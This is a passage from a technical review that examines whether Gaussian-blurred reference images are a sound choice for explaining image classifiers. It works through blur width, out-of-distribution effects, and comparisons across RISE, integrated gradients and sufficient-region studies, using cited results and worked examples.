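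Large, plain objects lose their outlines but keep their colour in the middle. At σ = 14, the centre of a plain disc on a plain background keeps 64% of its contrast if the disc is 40 pixels across, and more than 99% if it is 100 pixels across. At σ = 20, the figures are 39% and 96%.

How much a blurred image still helps a classifier depends on the class. An orange smudge in a bowl may be enough for the classifier to recognise "orange", while a brown smudge hardly helps it distinguish two breeds of terrier. Xu and colleagues' bridge and dog examples support using blur, since a σ of 6 was enough to remove most of the score for each.

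In Agarwal and Nguyen's bird photographs, the network recognised about twice as many birds when they were blurred as when they were filled in with flat grey, a difference of 13 percentage points. Both versions had the same outline and sharp background, so the difference should come from the colour and shading that blurring left inside the outline. This is only a rough estimate of how much they help recognition, and it may be too high, because a flat grey shape can itself disrupt the network.

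### Too little blur and too much

Brocki and Chung point out that blurring with a very small σ removes hardly any information, while a very large σ leaves a nearly constant colour. With σ = 100 on a 224-pixel input, a pattern that repeats once across the picture keeps only 2% of its contrast, so little remains except the average colour and perhaps a gentle gradient.

At that point, blur no longer has the advantage that makes its supporters prefer it to grey, because a mask search could use blur to draw shapes on a plain sky, just as it could use mid-grey.

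The blur width σ has to be large enough to hide the class and small enough for the fill to match its surroundings, and there may be no width that does both. Suppose a classifier recognises close-ups of oranges by the average colour of the picture. Every blur preserves that colour, so no σ hides the orange, though filling with the average colour of the whole dataset would hide it.

### One blurred region in a sharp picture

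Both Brunke and colleagues and Brocki and Chung judged their blur widths on completely blurred pictures. Most explanations blur only part of the picture, and the part left sharp may be enough to identify the class. Petsiuk and colleagues give this as a reason for using a constant colour in their deletion test, arguing that a good classifier can usually fill in the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse information left inside it. Sturmfels and colleagues similarly point out that a pixel's neighbours still reveal a lot about its original value, whatever replaces it.

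Published deletion scores fit this account. Petsiuk and colleagues and *Poly-CAM* both report scores for Grad-CAM, an attribution method that uses a network's internal activations and gradients. They tested it on the same two ImageNet classifiers but with different fills:

| Classifier | Deletion score with a constant colour (Petsiuk and colleagues) | Deletion score with a weak blur (*Poly-CAM*) |
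|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.123 | 0.31 |

The class probability stayed high for much longer with the blur than with the constant colour, but evidence left behind by the blur may not explain the whole gap. The constant colour may have lowered the probability partly by disrupting the network, and the two studies used different sets of pictures. The blur's actual spread was also only 2.9 pixels, so these figures can't show how a blur with a σ of 10 and a full kernel would perform.

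If blurring a region hardly changes the score, the rest of the image may be enough for recognition, or the blurred region may still contain evidence the classifier uses. Suppose that blurring a heron's head lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.85. One test is to replace the head with an equally blurred patch of reeds. If the score stays at 0.85, the blurred head was contributing nothing, and the neck and body were enough. If it falls to 0.50, the classifier was still using the blurred head.

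### Newer networks

The widths in the first table all come from work on networks released in 2016 or earlier. The choice of network may matter, judging by the Grad-CAM scores. VGG16 and ResNet-50 have similar deletion scores with a constant colour, but with the weak blur the score is much higher for ResNet-50, the better classifier. The same pattern holds for all eleven attribution methods in *Poly-CAM*'s main comparison, where the scores run from 0.14 to 0.23 for VGG16 and from 0.27 to 0.36 for ResNet-50.

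ResNet-50's higher confidence in sharp pictures may explain part of this, and two networks are too few to establish a trend. But if better networks can generally recognize images from less detail, a σ large enough to stop ResNet-50 from recognizing an image may be too small for later networks.

Work on robustness makes it more likely that the evidence survives blurring, because it aims to build networks that still recognise blurred pictures. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* tests convolutional networks and vision transformers on 40-pixel inputs, with σ from 0.1 to 1.6. A fall in accuracy counts as a weakness in that study, but it is what someone choosing a reference image wants. The strongest blur tested corresponds to a σ of 9 on a 224-pixel input, so it is weaker than the blurs that Fong and Vedaldi, Brocki and Chung, or Sturmfels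 and colleagues used.

### Calibrating the width

Since the right width depends on both the network and the class, the most direct way to settle the matter is to measure it for each combination:

1. Take the class's validation pictures and blur each one completely at about ten widths, using a kernel that reaches at least 3σ on each side.
2. Run the classifier and record the logit of the class as well as its probability.
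3. Find the smallest σ at which the logit is no higher, on average, than it is for equally blurred pictures of other classes.
4. Check that width on partly blurred pictures by swapping in blurred background, as with the heron's head and the reeds.

We need to compare against other blurred pictures because blur may raise or lower a logit for every picture, whatever it shows. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures for each of its 1,000 classes, so the first three steps would take about 500,000 runs for the blurred pictures, or ten passes through the validation set. These runs are needed only once per network.

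If each class has its own blur width, heat maps for two classes might use different fills, which makes them harder to compare. Using the larger of the two widths for both would avoid this, provided that it doesn't turn the fill into a flat colour. For some classes, such as oranges that a classifier recognises by colour alone, the logit may stay too high at every width. A blurred reference can't reveal what the classifier relies on for those classes, so their heat maps need another fill.

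## Does a partly blurred image still resemble the images the classifier was trained on?

Suppose that blurring a heron's head lowers the classifier's "heron" score from 0.90 to 0.55. The drop measures the head's importance only if none of it occurs because the blurred patch looks unlike the training images. Supporters of blur assume that replacing a region with its blurred copy keeps the picture on or near the natural-image manifold, in which case the drop would reflect only the lost evidence.

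*DRIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, has notation that makes this assumption precise. At a photograph x on the manifold M, the possible directions of change split into two groups:

ℝⁿ = T_xM ⊕ N_xM

Here n is the number of colour values in the picture. The tangent directions T_xM run along the manifold, as when the light gets slightly brighter. The normal directions N_xM are perpendicular to it and lead to pictures that no camera would take. Every change is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part, and the assumption is that blurring a region has only a small normal part. However, the argument in *DRIFT* is about small changes, and a blur of σ = 10 is not small. A large change can leave the curved manifold even if it follows a tangent direction.

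The assumption combines three claims:

- Photographs contain out-of-focus regions, so the classifier met such regions in training.
- A blurred fill adds no sharp edges.
- The classifier responds to a blurred region as if its content were absent.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. A blurred patch might blend in perfectly, for example, and still count as evidence for fog.

### How much blur a camera produces

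Some photographs are blurred. *Revisiting Image Manipulation Localization under Realistic Manipulation Scenarios* (2025) uses Gaussian blur to imitate the defocus and motion blur caused by imperfect optics or camera shake. It is less clear whether photographs are as blurred as a reference image, or blurred in the same places.

A lens spreads an out-of-focus point into a disc. A uniform disc of radius r has the same spread as a Gaussian with σ = r/2, so σ = 10 corresponds to a disc 40 pixels across, or 18% of the width of a 224-pixel picture. For a distant background, the width of the disc on the camera's sensor is

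disc width = (F / N) × F / (s − F)

where F is the focal length, N the f-number and s the distance to the subject in focus. A 400 mm lens with an f-number of 5.6, focused on a heron 7 metres away, gives a disc of 4.3 mm. That is 18% of the height of a full-frame sensor, so a wildlife photograph can have this much blur behind the bird. A phone with a 7 mm lens and an f-number of 1.8, focused at one metre, gives a disc of 0.03 mm. On a sensor 7 mm high, that is less than one pixel after the picture has shrunk to 224 pixels. Blur at σ = 10 does occur in photographs, then, but mostly in those taken with long lenses or from very close up.

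The location of the blur is a bigger problem. Defocus depends on depth, so parts of a scene at the same distance from the camera are equally sharp. Blurring the reeds far behind a heron imitates a lens reasonably well, but blurring the heron's head and leaving its neck sharp does not, because the head and neck are at nearly the same distance. Neither a sliding square nor a mask search takes depth into account.

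Even a mask that follows the depth boundary exactly doesn't quite reproduce a photograph. Suppose the heron has a brightness of 200 and the dark water behind it 60. A Gaussian blur of the whole picture with σ = 10 pixels raises the water to 130 right beside the heron's outline, 82 at a distance of 10 pixels and 63 at 20 pixels. Replacing only the water with its blurred version therefore leaves a pale halo around the sharp bird. In a real photograph focused on the bird, the water would stay close to 60 right up to the outline.

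Some pictures contain blurred patches unrelated to depth, because people blur faces and number plates for privacy. If a classifier was trained on such pictures, an image with blurred patches may resemble its training data. The classifier may also have learned that these patches tend to occur on people and cars, in which case a blurred patch is evidence of a person or car and doesn't represent absence.

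A sharp photograph and its blurred copy can both resemble the training images while a mixture of the two does not. Sarpong and Commey give an example with two features that always have equal values in the data. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) both follow this rule, but taking one value from each gives (1, 0), which breaks it. Similarly, a mask can leave the head and the neck with degrees of blur that each occur in photographs, but not together.

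This distinction may explain why Sarpong and Commey's survey classifies blur in two ways. One figure labels a blurred reference image "in-distribution" and shows a path from it to the input that stays within the training data. A later passage lists blurring among the changes that typically take inputs far from the manifold. Both could be right, because the figure concerns a completely blurred image while the passage concerns tests that alter selected features. But the survey doesn't draw this distinction. The figure is only a two-dimensional sketch, and the survey gives no measurements of blurred images to support either statement.

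### Edges at the border of the mask

Whether a blurred fill adds edges depends on where the border of the mask runs. The same heron and water give the following steps in brightness across a hard border, with a blur of σ = 10 or a mid-grey fill of 127:

| Where the border runs | Kept pixel | Blurred pixel next to it | Step with blur | Step with grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the water, 20 pixels outside the outline | 60 | 63 | 3 | 67 |
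| Along the heron's outline | 60 | 130 | 70 | 67 |
| Inside the body, 20 pixels from the outline | 200 | 197 | 3 | 73 |

A partly blurred image still resembles the training images in plain areas, such as the sky where a mask search drew its shapes. Along the bird's outline, blur leaves an edge as strong as the one grey makes. The original image already had an edge there, with a step of 140, which blur reduces to 70. A tight mask around the bird therefore preserves the bird's shape.

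Textured areas are harder to judge. Suppose the border crosses a bed of reeds whose brightness swings 50 levels above and below its average every 14 pixels. Blurring removes almost all of this variation. The average brightness still matches on both sides, but individual pixels along the border can differ by up to 50 levels, and the texture stops abruptly. A photograph can have such a boundary where a sharp object stands in front of a distant background, though not normally across the middle of a reed bed. A soft-edged mask helps by spreading the change over several pixels, but the texture still disappears without any apparent cause in the scene.

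### What accuracy on blurred pictures can show

A more direct approach is to run classifiers on blurred pictures and count their errors. Dodge and Karam did this in 2016 and found that the networks of the time were particularly vulnerable to blur and noise. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned such tests into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet pictures with various kinds of artificial damage, including defocus blur.

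Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested more recent networks with nine kinds of damage from that line of work. They built one classifier on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, and another on DINO v2, which Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. These are the accuracies on the original pictures and under defocus blur, averaged over several strengths:

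| Dataset | Network | Original pictures | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CLIP | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet | DINO v2 | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Food101 | CLIP | 92.0% | 81.7% |
| Food101 | DINO v2 | 94.1% | 87.0% |

Liu and colleagues chose blur strengths that occur in realistic editing. At those strengths, DINO v2 still classified 82% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, so the blur did not confuse it much. This mildly supports the claim that blur is familiar to the classifier, but blur this weak makes a poor reference image because it doesn't hide the class.

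High accuracy on blurred images is easier to interpret than low accuracy. If a network still recognises most of them, they must contain enough evidence and can't be too strange for the network to classify. Low accuracy could mean that the blur removed the evidence, or that the evidence remains in a form the network never learned to use. The stronger blur needed for a reference image produces this ambiguous result.

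Liu and colleagues also measured how much blur changes a picture's embedding, the list of numbers that a network turns the picture into. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and, for each picture, found the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all its damaged versions. A radius of 0 means that the damage does not change the embedding. On ImageNet, the average radius for a mid-sized DINO v2 was 0.146 under defocus and 0.038 under JPEG compression. Two embeddings in a ball of radius 0.146 can be up to 17 degrees apart. Defocus gave the largest radius of all nine kinds of damage for both networks in the table. It also reduced DINO v2's accuracy on ImageNet the most, although CLIP's accuracy fell slightly more under an imitation of frosted glass than under defocus.

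A large radius leaves the same ambiguity, because an embedding can move when blurring removes evidence or when it makes the picture look odd. The radius also measures only the distances between versions of one picture, not their distance from the training images. A blurred heron could be far from the sharp heron and still be close to thousands of misty training photographs.

Retraining can partly separate the two causes. Sarpong and Commey explain this logic in their account of the retraining test ROAR. To apply it to blur with invented numbers, a network might classify 87% of sharp pictures correctly but only 50% of strongly blurred ones, while a new network trained on blurred pictures gets 75% of them right. The blurred pictures must still contain the evidence needed to recover those 25 points, so missing information can't explain that part of the loss for a network that has learned to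 use that evidence. The remaining 12 points are the best estimate of the accuracy lost because the blur destroyed information. This split is only approximate, because the original network may never have used the evidence that the new one found.

There may be a version that needs less computation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for 50 passes over 20,000 pictures, pulling the embeddings of damaged pictures towards those of the originals. This brought the embeddings closer together and hardly changed the accuracy on undamaged pictures. They used JPEG compression as the default damage, but the same procedure would work with partly blurred pictures.

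### Distance from the training pictures

Picard and colleagues measured the strangeness of an altered picture separately from the removal of information. They measured strangeness as the distance between the classifier's internal features for the altered picture and those for the most similar training picture. They measured information removal by the fall in the logits.

They found that the reference images that removed the most information also pushed pictures furthest from the training data, while those that kept pictures close to it removed little. Their own computed image did better on both counts, but it had an advantage because the network computes the logits from the same activations that this image keeps near zero. They also point out that when the activations are zero, the nearest-neighbour distance can't exceed the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set.

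The trade-off may not hold for Gaussian blur, which was not tested. The eleven reference images tested were five flat colours (zero, a random colour, the dataset's average and median, and the picture's own average), two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels, and two ways of scrambling the waves that make up the picture, one shuffling their strengths and the other their positions. Blur leaves the positions unchanged and weakens finer waves more, so a scrambled picture is a poor substitute for a blurred one.

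The picture's average colour is more useful, since the image approaches it as the blur widens. The widths people use produce images between that flat colour and the original photograph. The measurements don't show whether these partly blurred images offer a better compromise than the other reference images, but plotting ten blur widths on the same two scales would.

How much of the picture is replaced also matters. Picard and colleagues found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were out of distribution by their measure, whereas most of the deletion score came from pictures still close to the training data. The early pictures in insertion contain hardly any of the photograph. If blur behaves similarly, small deletions carry a fairly low risk of producing out-of-distribution pictures, and methods that look for a small region to preserve carry a higher one. When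 Fong and colleagues preserve 5% of a picture, they blur the other 95%.

Picard and colleagues write in their main text that their ResNet-50 confidently chose a class for a picture made entirely of reference pixels with "most" of their references. But in the appendix, which shows eight references, they write that this happened with "some".

The results of the same test would mean something different for blur. If a completely blurred image of a heron still scores highly for "heron", the blur has failed to remove all the evidence for that class. A high score for "fountain" would mean that the blur has added evidence for another class, and only this result would contradict the claim that the network treats blur as absence.

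Nearest-neighbour distance can also fail to detect when the classifier treats blur as part of the scene. For example, a blurred image of a heron may have features almost identical to those of a training photograph of fog. The distance is then small, so the blurred image counts as ordinary by this measure.

### The ptarmigan and the patch of noise

How misleading an unfamiliar fill can be is clear from an example in Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*. The classifier VGG19 gave a photograph of a ptarmigan, a kind of grouse, a probability of 0.44 for the right class. Yi and colleagues then used an older method to replace part of the picture with random values from a Gaussian distribution:

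| Replaced part | Probability of "ptarmigan" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Part of the background | 0.16 |
| The bird | 0.19 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that the probability fell because the noise made the picture unfamiliar, not because the background mattered more than the bird. To support this, they filled the background with patches from a generator that predicts each patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the 24 × 24 pixels around it. The probability hardly changed, and the resulting heat map highlighted the bird.

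Their reading is probably right, but the comparison uses only one photograph and doesn't prove it. Background can be real evidence for a bird that lives in a distinctive habitat, and a generator that repaints the habitat would keep the probability high for that reason, as with the snow behind the husky.

The ptarmigan example uses Gaussian noise, not Gaussian blur. Noise creates strong contrasts between neighbouring pixels everywhere, whereas a blurred background has almost none. Agarwal and Nguyen used grey squares, which changed the score even when they lay outside the object. Both experiments show that an unfamiliar fill can cause large false attributions, but neither measures how large they would be for blur. Repeating the ptarmigan test with a blurred background would take a few seconds.

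### Satellite, thermal and medical images

The argument from photography is weaker for pictures that don't come from an ordinary camera. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examine classifiers that label land use in satellite and aerial images. In one example, blacking out a patch of farmland raised the score for "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the picture black, the score was still 0.38. They also point out that a value of zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image, and that near-infrared bands always contain some radiation.

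Blur avoids impossible values. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of real measurements, so it lies between the lowest and the highest value in its band. A blurred thermal image, for example, contains only temperatures that could occur in that scene.

Satellite images, however, are hardly ever partly out of focus, because the whole scene is at practically the same distance from the sensor. A completely blurred satellite image resembles one from a lower-resolution instrument. If each pixel covers 10 metres of ground, a blur with σ = 10 pixels spreads it over about 100 metres. If the classifier was trained on images from several instruments, its training set might include similar images. But blurring one field in a sharp image creates a mix of two resolutions that no satellite would produce.

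Klotz and colleagues add that these scenes have no background in the usual sense, since every part belongs to some class. A blurred fill therefore has no neutral surroundings to blend into. Near the edge of a field, blurring mixes the field with the adjacent forest, and the mixture may resemble a third class, such as scrubland.

X-ray machines have no lens to focus, so their images can blur when the patient moves, for instance, but not because one organ is behind another. Blur can also imitate a medical finding. A healthy lung on a chest X-ray shows fine lines, which are blood vessels, and an area without them is a standard sign of a collapsed lung. A blur of σ = 10 on a 224-pixel image would erase most of these lines. A classifier could then take the blurred patch as evidence of a collapsed lung, so the claim that it treats blur as missing information would fail for a class a doctor might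 be asking about. Blur suits retinal photographs better, because the camera that takes them can be out of focus.

### Experiments that would settle the point

A useful experiment would compare artificial blur with real defocus. The experimenter would photograph each scene from a tripod at several focus settings, so that the background is sharp in one picture and out of focus in another. They would then use a mask to blur the background of the sharp picture, match the amount of blur to that of the lens, and run a classifier on both versions. If the scores and nearest-neighbour distances agree, the artificially blurred image is as close to the network's training images as the defocused one. Moving the same mask so that it cuts across objects would show how much of a blurred image's difference from the training images comes from ignoring depth.

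To test whether a fall in score reflects lost evidence, researchers need to know where the evidence is. They could paste a small symbol onto unrelated photographs and train a classifier to name the symbol. The rest of each picture is then irrelevant by construction, so if blurring a patch elsewhere lowers the score, the cause is that the blurred image differs from the training images. Suppose the score is 0.95, blurring a distant patch lowers it to 0.93, and blurring the symbol lowers it to 0.30. That difference from the training images would then account for only about 0.02 of the 0.65 fall caused by blurring the symbol, provided that a blurred patch is equally unusual in both places.

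Such a classifier might learn to ignore everything except the symbol, including fills that would disturb an ordinary network. The test therefore needs grey and noise as controls. If they clearly lower the score when they cover a patch far from the symbol and blur doesn't, the assumption behind blur holds for that network and blur width. If blur lowers the score about as much as grey does, the assumption is wrong there. If none of the three has an effect, the classifier is too insensitive to the fills for the test to work, and the researchers would have to add the symbol to the images in an ordinary classification task, where the rest of the picture still matters a little.

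## How much the explanation changes when the reference image changes

If a fill leaves evidence behind or is unlike the images the classifier was trained on, swapping it for another fill should change the heat map. Four works test this directly by changing only the reference image and keeping the picture, the classifier and the attribution method fixed. Some compare the explanations themselves, and others compare scores that grade the explanations.

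Two maps can get the same score and still mark different parts of the image. If a heron's head and feet matter equally to the classifier, a map that marks only the head and a map that marks only the feet get about the same deletion score. A changed score therefore shows that the map changed, provided the scoring procedure stayed the same, but the map can also change without changing the score.

### How RISE uses the reference image

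RISE, the random-mask method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs only the classifier's output. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on with probability p = 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid with smooth transitions until it is slightly bigger than the picture, and crop it at a random position. The result is a mask.
3. Replace the masked-out parts with the reference image, run the classifier and record the class probability.
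4. Repeat this thousands of times. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet-50.

The map S is the sum of all the masks, each weighted by the probability it produced:

S = 1/(p · N) · Σ f(compositeₖ) · Mₖ

Here N is the number of masks, Mₖ is the k-th mask and f is the class probability. (The formula in Brunke and colleagues leaves out the final Mₖ, without which the sum would be a single number, not a map.) A pixel's attribution is roughly the average class probability over the masks that kept it.

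The invented heron photograph from the start can be simplified to two regions, the head and the reeds. The complete picture scores 0.90. It scores 0.93 when grey replaces the reeds and 0.30 when grey replaces the head. Each region's attribution is the average of the two scores in which it is present, so the head gets (0.90 + 0.93)/2 = 0.915 and the reeds get (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60. If the picture instead scores 0.55 with the head blurred and 0.91 with the reeds blurred, the head gets 0.905 and the reeds get 0.725. The head still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 0.315 to 0.18.

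For a linear classifier, the effect of the reference has a simple form. If the masks switch each pixel on or off independently, the attribution of pixel j is

S_j = average score + (1 − p) · w_j · (x_j − r_j)

where w_j is the pixel's weight, x_j its value and r_j the value of the reference there. The last factor is the same difference from the reference that appears in integrated gradients. RISE never computes a gradient, but it has the same blind spot for pixels that match the reference.

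### Wings, feet and people in the maps of RISE

Brunke and colleagues ran RISE on ResNet-50 with five references: black, mid-grey, white, the average colour and a blurred copy at σ = 10. They used 16,384 masks per map and always explained the highest-scoring class.

Brunke and colleagues print four pictures for which the RISE maps differ between reference images. In a picture of several people, one reference made RISE highlight more of them than another did. In a picture of a bird, the highlighted part moved from the left wing to the feet. They conclude that a RISE map can change completely with the reference.

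They rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before colouring it, so a uniform change in strength would not show. The two heron maps above would look identical, with the head at 1 and the reeds at 0. The values at the bird's wing and feet must therefore have changed relative to the rest of the map. Rescaling can also exaggerate a change, because it stretches even a nearly flat map over the full range of colours.

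Random masks alone could produce such differences. To rule this out, Brunke and colleagues ran RISE several times with new masks and kept only pictures whose maps agreed across runs. They measured agreement with the L² distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences between two maps. They set the limit at 2,000, the most common distance in a sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and checked by eye that it gave sensible results.

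With the standard settings and the average colour as the fill, only 389 of 1,000 pictures met this limit, even with 32,768 masks per run. The reference experiment used half as many masks, which makes the random error about 1.4 times as large, so fewer pictures would probably have met it.

This filter makes the differences between the printed maps more believable, because repeated runs with the same reference gave nearly the same map. But it also limits the conclusion to the minority of pictures on which RISE gives consistent maps. Brunke and colleagues chose the four examples because their maps differ, and they don't report how many pictures showed no such change. The experiment therefore shows that the reference can change which parts of a picture RISE highlights, but not how often it does.

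The excluded pictures may be unusual. One of them showed several goldfish, and almost every mask left at least one fish uncovered, so the score stayed high whatever the mask removed. Brunke and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the disagreement between runs, and the formula supports that explanation. It divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, p · N, rather than the actual number, which varies by about half a percent from pixel to pixel with 32,768 masks. If every masked picture scores about 0.9, this alone adds random variation of about 0.005 to the map, which can hide small real differences between pixels. When they lowered p to 0.1, so that each mask showed fewer fish, the runs agreed.

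A blurred fill may make RISE maps less stable. If it leaves more evidence in the masked parts, the classifier's scores stay higher and differ less from mask to mask, so a stable map would need more masks. Someone who runs RISE once with 8,000 masks for each of two references can't tell how much of the difference between the maps comes from the references.

### Smaller sufficient regions with blur

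In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) compared black and blurred reference images for a different kind of explanation. They divided each picture into 7 × 7 = 49 patches and looked for small sets of patches that are enough for recognition. A set qualifies if the class keeps at least 90% of its original probability when the classifier is given only those patches, and this is not true of any smaller part of the set. For example, if the class has a probability of 0.90 for the whole picture, it must have at least 0.81 for the set.

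Trying every combination of 49 patches would take too long, so the study used a beam search. It starts with several of the patches that an existing heat map ranks highest. At each step it adds candidate patches to each set, runs the classifier on the results and keeps only the best-scoring sets, up to 15 in the widest search. The search stops when the sets reach the required probability.

Shitole and colleagues tested VGGNet, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. When they replaced the missing patches with black, 80% of the pictures had a sufficient set of at most 10 patches, about a fifth of the picture. When they used a highly blurred copy instead, sets of a given size explained more pictures. They plot this gain as a curve but don't state its size in the text.

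Their explanation, which the Oregon State group repeated in its later review, is that black patches create artificial borders that lower the classifier's score, while blur doesn't create such borders. The main experiment already softened the corners of each patch, but even a soft transition from a bright picture to black is a strong contrast.

Evidence left in the blurred patches would explain the result equally well, because the classifier would then be seeing more than the chosen patches. Suppose that three sharp patches of a heron score 0.70 when the rest of the image is black and 0.82 when it is blurred. The extra 0.12 could come from removing the black borders or from the pale, heron-shaped smudge around the patches. The three patches would be sufficient on their own only if it came from removing the borders. A simple check would be to repeat the comparison on images whose fully blurred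 copies score near zero. If blur still gave smaller sets of patches there, leftover evidence would be a less likely cause but still a possible one, because a smudge that scores near zero alone may raise the score when combined with sharp patches.

The curves also compare only the sizes of the sets, not their positions, so they don't show whether blur shrank the same sets or led the search to other parts of the object.

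The position of a sufficient set is hard to interpret in any case, because some pictures have more than one such set. With black as the fill, the widest search found two or more sets with no patches in common for at least 18% of pictures. (The paper's tables are inconsistent on how common this is. In one, two sets is the most frequent result, but in another, 79% of pictures have only one.) If a goldfinch's head and its wing are each enough for recognition with either fill, a search with black might return the head and a search with blur the wing. Both answers would be correct, and the difference would be due more to the search than to the reference.

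### Integrated gradients with three references

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, put numbers on the effect for three versions of integrated gradients:

- Ordinary integrated gradients follows a straight path.
- Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to avoid places where the gradient is erratic.
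- Spectral integrated gradients, their own method, uses the singular value decomposition. This splits the difference between input and reference into simple patterns, each made from one row profile and one column profile. The method adds the strongest patterns first and the weakest last.

They graded the maps by DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The test used ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet pictures.

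| Reference | Ordinary | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.147 | 0.078 | 0.032 |

Ordinary integrated gradients is the most sensitive of the three methods to the choice of reference image. Its score almost doubles when a blurred copy replaces a black image. Guided integrated gradients does best with the average colour instead, and the spectral method does best with black.

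The reference also affects the comparison between methods. The gap between the best and worst methods is 0.189 with a black reference, 0.060 with the average colour and 0.025 with blur. The order changes too, with the guided method coming second, first and last respectively. A paper that compares attribution methods using only a black reference, as is common, may therefore mostly measure how well each method works with that reference. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance.

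The table also helps explain the results of Blur Integrated Gradients, the gradual-sharpening method of Xu and colleagues. In the main comparison by Kim and colleagues, it scored 0.312 on ImageNet with ResNet18, against 0.159 for ordinary integrated gradients with a black reference. Ordinary integrated gradients reaches 0.304 with a blurred reference and a plain fade, so most of the advantage on this score seems to come from starting with a blurred image rather than from sharpening it gradually, although the two methods may have used different amounts of blur.

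Kim and colleagues attribute the sensitivity of ordinary integrated gradients to its straight path, which depends entirely on the difference between input and reference. This can't be the whole reason, because every path has to cover that difference. For a linear classifier, all three methods would be equally sensitive, because the path doesn't affect the explanation.

In a real network, one cause may be that the spectral path changes pixels that stay constant on the straight path. Take a block of 2 × 2 pixels in which three have a brightness of 1 and the fourth is black, with a black reference. On the straight path, the fourth pixel stays at 0, so it gets no credit. On the spectral path, the strongest pattern in the decomposition raises its brightness to about 0.4, and the second pattern returns it to 0. If the gradient differs between the pixel's brightening and its darkening, the pixel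 gets some credit, positive or negative. The spectral method can therefore give credit to the black parts of a killer whale even with a black reference. Kim and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The spectral maps got similar scores with all three references, with a range of 0.032, but the maps themselves may have differed much more. Kim and colleagues don't state how wide their blur was or which fill they used in the insertion and deletion tests. If they used a blurred fill, the tests may have given better scores to maps made with a blurred reference.

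### Twelve references on two networks

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried more references, but on their own method only. Their method also follows the straight path from the reference to the input. At each step it records the change in the class score, δf, and divides it among the pixels:

attribution of pixel i = Σ over steps of softmaxᵢ(g²/τ) · δf

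Here g is the list of gradients at that step. The softmax turns the squared gradients into positive weights that add up to 1, with larger weights for larger gradients. The constant τ, normally 3, controls how unequal the weights are. Unlike ordinary integrated gradients, the formula has no factor x_i − x′_i, so a pixel that matches the reference can still get credit. The reference affects the map only through the pictures along the path.

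Myana and colleagues compared five flat colours, two kinds of noise, a blurred copy and four scrambled versions of the picture. They used EVA-02, a vision transformer, and ResNet101, a convolutional network. The table gives half of the references and two of the scores:

| Reference | EVA-02: insertion | EVA-02: overlap with object | ResNet101: insertion | ResNet101: overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
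| Black | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| Average colour | 0.591 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.156 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.097 | 0.478 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |
| Shuffled blocks of the picture | 0.549 | 0.027 | 0.425 | 0.137 |

To measure overlap, they cut the map off at 19 thresholds and compared each region with a human-drawn outline of the object. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the thresholds. This score involves no fill, so any change in it must come from the map. The insertion score needs a fill, but Myana and colleagues don't specify one in their definition.

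Flat colours gave nearly the same results as black on both networks. On EVA-02, blur reduced the overlap by 26% and Gaussian noise reduced it by three quarters, but neither made much difference on ResNet101. EVA-02, the transformer, is therefore more sensitive on this measure. On insertion, the two networks are about equally sensitive, with a range of 0.07 each across all twelve references. One network of each type is too few to say whether transformers in general react more strongly.

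In the row for Gaussian noise, the insertion score on EVA-02 rose by 3% while most of the overlap with the object disappeared. The map must have changed a great deal, yet the insertion score alone would suggest a slight improvement. This may be because insertion uses only the order of the pixels, whereas overlap also depends on their values. For example, squaring every value in a map from 0 to 1 keeps the order the same but lowers 0.6 to 0.36 and 0.3 to 0.09, so the regions above most thresholds shrink. Noise may therefore have made the maps more concentrated without moving the most important pixels.

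Blur also did slightly worse than black on the deletion test, by 5% on EVA-02 and 3% on ResNet101. It did about 2% better than black for both networks on AIC, a test that restores pixels to a blurred picture and tracks accuracy. AIC starts from the same kind of image as the blurred reference, but that is unlikely to be the only reason blur did better than black, since all the flat colours except black did better than blur on ResNet101.

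A blurred reference greatly improves ordinary integrated gradients on DiffID but slightly harms the method of Myana and colleagues on insertion and deletion. Although the two groups used different networks, Kim and colleagues found the same pattern within one network, where their own method also did best with a black reference. Both groups chose their methods' settings with black as the default, which may have tuned the methods to it.

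Myana and colleagues also measured stability by the largest change in a map when they added small random disturbances to the picture, and some of the effects they found are harder to explain. On ResNet101, maps were about 130 times less stable with a randomly chosen flat colour as the reference image than with black, but only about twice as unstable with white or the average colour. On EVA-02, the random colour had no such effect.

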